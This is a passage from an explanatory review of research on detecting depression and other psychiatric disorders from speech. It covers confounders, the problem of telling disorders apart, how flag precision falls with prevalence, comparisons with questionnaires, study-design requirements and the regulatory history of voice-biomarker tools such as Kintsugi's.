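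A tool that listens to ordinary phone calls needs different evidence, because callers may never mention their mood. In *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results depend on the question speakers are asked. They grouped transcripts from 1,338 French speakers by topic automatically, without using diagnoses, and checked whether depression differed between the groups. The associations were strongest when speakers were asked how they felt and how they had been sleeping, with the topic groups accounting for 19 per cent of the variation in PHQ-9 scores. For questions about past or future events, the groups accounted for at most 5 per cent.

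When people described their last 24 hours, the topic groups also differed by age and sex, accounting for 27 per cent of the variation in age. A model trained on such answers could learn how younger and older people spend their days and, if the depressed group is younger, appear to detect depression.

Cortal and colleagues also analysed the ANDROIDS interviews, which are mostly about everyday life, and found a very strong association between topic and diagnosis (0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1). Patients in that dataset can be identified from the interviewers' prompts alone, so some of this association may come from interviewers asking patients different questions.

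### What else the voice reveals

Voices differ far more between people than one person's voice does between good and bad weeks. *Method Matters* reports on recordings of about a minute each from 143 patients at a chronic pain clinic. Of these patients, 120 were women and more than 60 per cent had depression. Because everyone was a patient at the same clinic, the model could not succeed merely by telling patients from healthy volunteers.

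The researchers plotted embeddings of short stretches of speech from two men and two women. The points separated by sex and by individual speaker. In a second plot, of nine women, the points did not separate by level of distress. With so few speakers, individual differences were likely to stand out, and a classifier can use differences too small to see in a two-dimensional plot. But the plots do show how much information about sex and identity a model could use.

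The classifier was trained on 88 standard acoustic features, and no patient's recordings appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows its best results on the full sample and on 52 women who had rated their distress as either very low or very high.

| | Full sample | 52 women at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy from always choosing the larger group | 64.2% | 50% |
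| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J | 0.11 | 0.30 |

When the researchers kept only the 52 women at the extremes, accuracy did not rise, but the gain over guessing grew from about two percentage points to 15. A single question asking the women to rate their own distress was 86 per cent accurate, though the comparison favours the question because the researchers had used its answers to choose the women. Adding the voice features raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent, but with so few people, an increase of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.1).

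Removing all information about identity would probably not solve the problem, because it may also remove signs of depression. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) report in *Manifestation of depression in speech* that these signs overlap with the characteristics that software uses to recognise speakers. This may be one reason why the adversarial training tested by Yeh and colleagues did so little for accuracy on new speakers.

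Medication is a confounder because it varies with diagnosis. Berardi and colleagues compared 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 with depression, matched for age and sex. Twelve of the people with schizophrenia took antipsychotics, compared with one of those with depression. A rule that labelled everyone on antipsychotics as having schizophrenia and everyone else as having depression would be right for 31 of the 40 people, or 77.5 per cent. The simplest version of their speech model was 65.3 per cent accurate, and a more flexible version was 93.2 per cent accurate.

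The speech model had no access to prescriptions, but antipsychotics can affect speech, so the flexible model could have learned some mixture of the illness and its treatment. It probably did not separate the groups by how depressed people were at the time, because the depression group averaged 6.2 on the Hamilton scale, below the lowest usual cut-off of 8, and the schizophrenia group averaged 8.4. The large jump in accuracy came from changing one setting and was measured on 40 people, so it also needs confirmation in a new sample.

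Healthy volunteers can also differ from patients in education. In Berardi and colleagues' study, the volunteers had about 15 years of education and both patient groups had about 12, a difference that could affect how people describe a picture.

Old age and tiredness affect speech in some of the same ways as psychiatric illness. Slow speech, long pauses and simple sentences are typical of both schizophrenia and old age. In one small experiment that Uy and colleagues describe, a model identified sleep-deprived people with 94 per cent accuracy, although several easily interpreted features did not differ significantly on their own. Poor sleep and tiredness are also symptoms of depression. If a study compares patients who sleep badly with well-rested volunteers, its model may learn to detect tiredness, and would then flag new parents and night-shift workers as depressed. Cortal and colleagues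 found that the topics associated with depression scores were associated nearly as strongly with anxiety, insomnia and fatigue.

### Telling one disorder from another

Most studies compare one group of patients with healthy people, so a model can do well by learning general signs of being unwell. Clinicians often have to decide which disorder a clearly unwell person has. Hansen, Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*, tested models on both separating patients from controls and telling disorders apart. Their 420 Danish speakers included 67 with depression, 106 with schizophrenia and 46 with autism, and the rest were controls matched to each group. Everyone described short films of moving triangles. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the best models.

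| Diagnosis | Compared with matched controls | Choosing among three diagnoses and "control" |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.67–0.92 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.71–0.83 | 0.15–0.66 |
| Autism | 0.54–0.75 | 0.35–0.44 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the models trained on a single disorder may have relied on signs that several disorders share. Depression and schizophrenia both reduce variation in pitch, for example, and anxiety is common in all three conditions.

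Some of the drop occurs because F1 depends on the proportion of patients in the test set. Each diagnosis had six patients. Compared with six matched controls, a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of 0.80. With the same sensitivity and specificity in the full test set of 36 people, it would wrongly flag six of the 30 others, and F1 would fall to 0.57. This could account for the whole drop for depression and much of the drop for autism, but the weakest schizophrenia scores fell further. With so few patients, one person changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, so the exact figures are unreliable.

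Age differences may also have made depression easier to identify. The depressed participants averaged 34.5 years of age, compared with 27 or 28 for the other two patient groups. A model could therefore use age to help rule out schizophrenia and autism, though not to distinguish depressed participants from their controls, who were of similar age.

Berardi and colleagues found similar reductions in pausing and talking rate in depression and schizophrenia. Compared with healthy people, patients with depression made 16 per cent fewer pauses per minute and had an 8 per cent lower talking rate, while the reductions in schizophrenia were 17 and 10 per cent. Pitch variation was 14.5 per cent lower in schizophrenia but only 1.4 per cent lower in depression. The small difference in depression conflicts with the usual finding that depression flattens pitch, perhaps because these patients had few current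 symptoms.

Other teams have also had some success in separating depression from schizophrenia. *Identifying psychiatric manifestations in schizophrenia and depression from audio-visual behavioural indicators* reports a balanced accuracy of 84.7 per cent for 103 people with schizophrenia and 50 with depression. The model used facial expressions and body movement as well as speech, so we cannot tell from this figure how much speech contributed. The recordings also came from two studies. If one study supplied most of the patients with one diagnosis, the model could have learned differences between the studies' recordings.

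Depression and bipolar disorder are hard to tell apart, and the distinction affects treatment. *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder* (2026) puts the risk of mistaking bipolar disorder for major depression at more than 40 per cent when a clinician first assesses the patient during a depressive phase. *Exploring the ability of vocal biomarkers in distinguishing depression from bipolar disorder* (Pan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared healthy controls with people who had depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Voice features could separate depression from schizophrenia, but did poorly at separating depression from bipolar disorder in patients whose mood was stable.

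That failure is surprising if the features reflect current mood, because only one of the two groups was depressed at the time. The bipolar patients' voices may stay altered between episodes, or the features may reflect something both groups share, such as medication or long-term illness. Distinguishing a depressive episode in bipolar disorder from one in major depression is probably harder, since the symptoms are alike. One study of phone calls, included in the review by Zaher and colleagues, reported an AUC of only 0.58 for distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression.

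*Differentiation between depression and bipolar disorder in child and adolescents* (2024) reports a far better result. The study included 50 young people with depression, 50 with bipolar disorder and 50 healthy controls, and its model classified 95.6 per cent of the test set correctly. The reported percentages are consistent with two errors in a test set of 45 people. The model identified every bipolar patient, but if the test set included only 15, the true sensitivity could be as low as 78 per cent. The test participants also came from the same collection as the training data, so until someone repeats the test elsewhere, the result is weak evidence against the poorer results in adults.

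Many patients have more than one disorder, so a classifier that must choose between "depression", "anxiety" and "control" will be partly wrong about someone who has both depression and an anxiety disorder. Hansen and colleagues suggest predicting symptoms or cognitive abilities instead, which clinicians already assess and which can occur in several disorders. They could not do this with their data because they did not have anxiety and depression scores for every participant.

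## What would a study have to show before a clinic could rely on it?

Before relying on a speech model, a clinic would need to know how often the model is right about patients like its own, and whether it finds anything that staff and questionnaires miss. Researchers have rarely measured either.

### How often a flag is right

Precision falls as the illness gets rarer, as an earlier example showed. In the 57 studies in Maran and colleagues' review that gave the figure, an average of 45.9 per cent of participants were depressed. With the pooled best sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.83, precision is

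(0.459 × 0.84) / (0.459 × 0.84 + 0.541 × 0.17) = 0.81,

the same as the precision that Maran and colleagues pooled directly from the studies.

Among 1,000 patients at a general practice where 10 per cent are depressed, the same test would flag 84 of the 100 who are depressed and 153 of the 900 who are not, so only 35 per cent of the patients it flagged would be depressed. A test with the pooled worst results would flag 63 depressed patients and 360 others, which lowers that share to 15 per cent.

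| Share of those tested who are depressed | Flags that are right, best results | Flags that are right, worst results |
|---|---|---|
| 45.9% (the average study) | 81% | 57% |
| 20% | 55% | 28% |
| 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 5.7% (adults worldwide) | 23% | 9% |

Even the "best" column is probably optimistic, since its sensitivity and specificity may come from different models.

A screening tool's flags are less often right where depression is less common. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested software from Kintsugi, a company that employed three of the five authors. They recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them five dollars to fill in the PHQ-9 and talk for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" They trained the model on 10,442 people and evaluated it on another 4,456. It had a sensitivity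 of 71.3 per cent and a specificity of 73.5 per cent, and 69.3 per cent of its flags were right. But just over 45 per cent of the volunteers had scores in the depressed range, while Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6 per cent. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 20 per cent of flags would be right.

These figures also leave out 920 of the 4,456 people because their scores fell in a middle band where the tool gives no verdict and recommends further evaluation. With them included, fewer than six in ten people got a correct verdict. The team had already discarded 6,574 of 21,472 otherwise eligible participants (31 per cent) because their audio files were invalid. A clinic would have unusable recordings too, and would still have to assess those patients.

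A screening test can be useful even if its precision is low, because a flag only means that someone should look more closely. Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88 per cent for the PHQ-9, and at a prevalence of 10 per cent only 45 per cent of the people it flags would have depression. But the clinic needs enough staff to follow up everyone who is flagged. A clinician who treated a flag from the best speech models as a diagnosis would be wrong about two times in three.

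### Whether speech adds to what clinics already have

Mazur and colleagues' study could not show that the voice tool is better than the PHQ-9, because it used the PHQ-9 as the reference standard. The tool's accuracy against a clinician's diagnosis is probably lower than the published figures. If the PHQ-9 is right 88 per cent of the time, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the PHQ-9's, the tool's Youden's J against the diagnosis would be 0.34 instead of 0.45.

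A fair comparison scores speech and questionnaires against the same diagnosis. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, did this with 267 patients from ten German psychiatric clinics. Interviewers phoned the patients during their hospital treatment and again three, six and twelve months later, and diagnosed them using a structured clinical interview, the SCID. Of the 550 resulting recordings, 154 were of patients who had major depression at the time.

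The speech model used only the sound of the patient's voice. Bauer and colleagues kept all of a patient's recordings on the same side of each split and chose settings by nested cross-validation. They applied the usual cut-offs to three depression scales, two completed by clinicians and one by patients. The counts below come from the published results.

| Measure | Depressed cases found (of 154) | Others cleared (of 396) | Flags that were right | Youden's J |
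|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model | 109 | 244 | 42% | 0.32 |
| Hamilton scale (clinician) | 128 | 247 | 46% | 0.45 |
| QIDS-C (clinician) | 134 | 242 | 47% | 0.48 |
| PHQ-9 (patient) | 102 | 315 | 56% | 0.46 |

The speech model had a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, against 73 to 74 per cent for the scales. It found slightly more depressed cases than the PHQ-9 but raised nearly twice as many false alarms (152 against 81). The researchers also trained models on the answers to each scale, with and without speech. These models reached 73 to 76 per cent with speech and 72 to 75 per cent without, so speech added at most one percentage point. Results varied by six or seven points between test groups, so a one-point gain could easily be chance.

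The two clinician-rated scales had an advantage because they cover much the same ground as the diagnostic interview. The PHQ-9 had less of an advantage but still did better than speech. The task was also harder than in most studies, since everyone had recently had depression and the model had to tell who still did, which is close to what a clinic monitoring discharged patients would need. Bauer and colleagues cite a minimum standard of 80 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity for finding cases, which neither the speech model nor any of the three scales met. They concluded that speech analysis is not yet ready for clinical practice. They tried only one kind of model, so a newer one might do better, but Menne and colleagues' more recent test, described earlier, also found that speech added almost nothing to a questionnaire.

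The best argument for screening by speech is convenience. According to Mazur and colleagues, fewer than 4 per cent of primary care visits in the United States include screening for depression, so a less accurate test that runs on every call might find more people. Suppose that 86 of 1,000 patients would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Giving the questionnaire to 4 per cent of the 1,000 would find about three of them. A voice tool that had the accuracy Mazur and colleagues reported, and returned a result for 80 per cent of patients, would flag about 243 people, 49 of them correctly. Giving the questionnaire to those 243 people would then find 49 cases, compared with about 21 among 243 patients picked at random.

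Giving everyone the questionnaire would find all 86, and Bauer and colleagues estimate that it takes about five minutes to complete and interpret. The voice tool is therefore useful only to a clinic that can follow up 243 people but can't get 1,000 to fill in a form. Accuracy studies don't measure how common such clinics are.

### The steps of a sound study

Researchers should first decide who will use the tool, on whom, and what the user will do with the result. Gupta (2025) explains in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that the evidence needed depends on these choices. Developers of a diagnostic aid have to understand how it fits with existing methods of assessment, while developers of a monitoring tool may need repeated measurements showing that it detects clinically important changes. "Detecting depression"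 is too vague a purpose to determine the evidence needed. Kintsugi was more specific in planning a later trial. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a tool for licensed care providers to screen patients aged 22 and older for signs of a current moderate to severe depressive episode, alongside the usual assessment.

The researchers should then recruit consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible who comes to that kind of clinic over some period. The sample would then include people with mild symptoms, other illnesses, medication and poor phone lines in realistic proportions. Mazur and colleagues had a large sample, but participants chose to answer an advertisement, and the researchers suspect that depressed people were more likely to do so. Bauer and colleagues came much closer to the ideal by studying patients in routine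 care. However, they had recordings for only 267 of the 472 people in the trial that supplied their data, and that trial required internet access and excluded people with psychotic, bipolar or substance use disorders.

A clinician who has not seen the software's result should diagnose every participant at about the time of the recording. Bauer and colleagues met this condition by default, because the interviews took place between 2013 and 2015, long before they built the model. Even a structured interview can give the wrong diagnosis, which limits how accurate any model can appear.

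Researchers measure agreement between clinicians with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two clinicians diagnose the same number of people, their kappa equals the Youden's J of one scored against the other. Chang, Kintsugi's founder, argued from this kind of disagreement in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides for an FDA advisory committee. The slides give a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5, the current version of the interview, next to a benchmark of 75 per cent sensitivity and specificity. That benchmark requires a J of at least 0.5, so if kappa really were 0.28, a second clinician using the same interview would fail it.

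The figure of 0.28 probably comes from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians did not use the SCID, so the argument is weaker than it looks. A study could settle the matter by having two clinicians independently interview some of the participants. Readers could then compare how well the model and the second clinician each agree with the first.

The researchers should calculate the sample size before recruiting. Chang's slides describe the 75 per cent as a lower bound with a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the whole interval has to lie above it. If the tool's true sensitivity is 80 per cent, that takes about 246 depressed people, as calculated earlier. Kintsugi planned to recruit up to 1,000 adults. The slides mention an indeterminate rate of 35 per cent, so about a third of people would get no result. If 8.6 per cent of 1,000 adults were depressed, about 56 depressed people would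 get a result, and the tool would have to identify 48 of them (86 per cent) to pass. Recruiting extra people with depression would provide enough cases, but the researchers must then recalculate precision for the prevalence in ordinary practice.

The more careful studies now commonly keep each person's recordings on one side of every data split. Fewer fix the whole model in advance, including its features, its threshold and how it handles bad recordings. Mazur and colleagues describe only a training set and a validation set, which they used to train and tune the model and evaluate its performance, so the people in the validation set may have influenced the thresholds. Danylenko and Unold found that 47 of 66 papers did not describe the training procedure in enough detail, and an outside team cannot test a model that it cannot rebuild or obtain. Developers can still improve a fixed model later,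 and the FDA has a procedure for managing such updates, the Predetermined Change Control Plan.

The next step, which few studies have reached, is to test the fixed model at clinics that had no part in building it. One successful external test would not be enough, judging by research on predicting treatment response. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies that externally tested such models for patients with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders. Only two were rated low concern for both their methods and their relevance to practice. Pooled discrimination, on a scale comparable to AUC, was 0.72, but the range expected for a new study was 0.46 to 0.89, from no better than guessing to very good.

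A model that estimates severity needs testing in the population where a clinic would use it, because an error that looks tolerable in one group may make the model useless in another. The better-documented models in Danylenko and Unold's review were wrong by around four to five points on the PHQ-8. In a survey they cite of 287,530 people in 29 European countries, three-quarters scored about 4.5 or less, so an error of five points would be larger than most people's entire score.

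Burghoorn and colleagues list calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones) among the requirements for using a prediction model, along with discrimination, external validation and whether a busy clinic can collect the information the model needs. Suppose a model trained on a sample in which 45.9 per cent of people were depressed gives Ruth, the speaker from the earlier example, a risk of 0.7. Even if that risk is correct for the sample, it is too high for a clinic where 10 per cent are depressed. Ruth's odds of depression in the sample are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The overall odds are 0.85 in the sample and 0.11 in the clinic, so her odds in the clinic are 2.33 × 0.11 / 0.85, or about 0.3, which is a risk of about 23 per cent. Researchers can make this correction if they know the local prevalence, but they would still need to check the corrected risks against diagnoses. Neither Bauer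 and colleagues nor Mazur and colleagues report a calibration check.

The researchers should also report results by sex, age and language. Mazur and colleagues found a sensitivity of 74.0 per cent in women and 59.3 per cent in men, so the tool missed about four in ten of the men who scored as depressed. They suggest that the model had too few men to learn from, since men made up only 27 per cent of the training group. But specificity was 68.9 per cent in women and 83.9 per cent in men, which gives a J of 0.43 for both. The model therefore separated depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in each sex, although the sensitivities alone would suggest that it works worse for men. A lower threshold for men might have closed most of the gap in sensitivity.

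Bauer and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern. Sensitivity was 73 per cent in women and 67 per cent in men, and specificity was 57 per cent in women and 68 per cent in men. In patients aged 18 to 29, sensitivity was 92 per cent and specificity 48 per cent, but this group supplied only 45 recordings, probably about a dozen of them from depressed patients. Each of the two studies used a single language.

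The last step is a trial of whether patients benefit. Researchers could randomly assign some general practices to receive the software's results and others to carry on as usual. After six months, they would compare how many patients had started suitable treatment, how severe patients' symptoms were, and how many people without depression had been assessed unnecessarily. An accurate tool could fail to help patients if clinicians ignored its flags or already knew who was depressed, or if no treatment was available, while a less accurate tool could help by prompting conversations that would not otherwise have taken place. No such trial appears to have been published for a psychiatric speech tool. Chang's slides report a 19-fold return on investment at one customer, but this is the customer's own estimate and does not measure patients' health.

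### Regulators and clinical trials

No regulator appears to have authorised software that detects a psychiatric disorder from the sound of a person's voice. Gupta's examples of authorised digital tools for assessing mental health are two computerised attention tests for ADHD and two aids for diagnosing autism in children. One autism aid uses scored video and answers to questions, and the other tracks eye movements. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by November 2025, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), so using AI does not in itself rule out authorisation.

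Kintsugi seems to have come closest in the United States. It chose the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no authorised equivalent. Chang's slides list four one-hour meetings with the FDA, one a year from 2022 to 2025. The first two covered the reference standard, the third covered the required sensitivity and specificity, and the fourth covered studies of clinical usefulness and of how people would use the tool.

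The company's main trial followed several of the steps above. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a prospective study of up to 1,000 English-speaking American adults that compared the tool's output with a clinician's SCID-5 diagnosis. It had no comparison group, so it could measure accuracy but not whether patients benefited. Enrolment was due to start in March 2025 and the study to finish that November. Chang describes the trial as double-blind in slides that do not give the tool's sensitivity or specificity. The results do not appear to be public.

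The FDA's summary of the November 2025 meeting describes Kintsugi's De Novo submission as upcoming, but the company had closed by mid-February 2026. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that it shut down after failing to secure clearance in time. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says that Kintsugi spent 16 million dollars on regulatory work and never filed the submission. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang blames timing and luck, and says that the company is making its core work public. Outside researchers can now test the technology on their own patients, which few commercial tools allow.

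The closure is weak evidence about the tool's accuracy, since a company can run out of money before it finishes a good study. Chang told the committee that the science was ready and that regulators were too slow. Without the trial's results, nobody outside the company can check whether the science was ready. Others at the hearing wanted stricter rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the FDA should require randomised trials for AI mental health tools, including those on the De Novo route.

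Asia Business Daily's *First Domestic Approval of AI Medical Device Assisting in Depression Diagnosis* reports that South Korea's regulator approved ACRYL-D01 in December 2024, the first software approved there for detecting depression. The tool analyses the words in records of interviews between clinicians and patients and gives psychiatrists a probability of depression. BioWorld's *Acryl cleared as Korea’s first AI DTx to screen, diagnose depression* describes its input as patients' medical records. Neither article gives the tool's accuracy. The approval is relevant to language models that read transcripts, but it provides little evidence about acoustic features.

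The French company Callyope is developing software that monitors patients through voice journals and phone calls. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists approval as a medical device for major depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia as one of the project's aims. A promotional profile by AI World mentions seven clinical studies under way with more than 1,000 patients. Because the software is meant to follow the same patients over time, the most useful result from those studies would be how often it detects a relapse before the patient's clinician does, and how many false alarms it raises.
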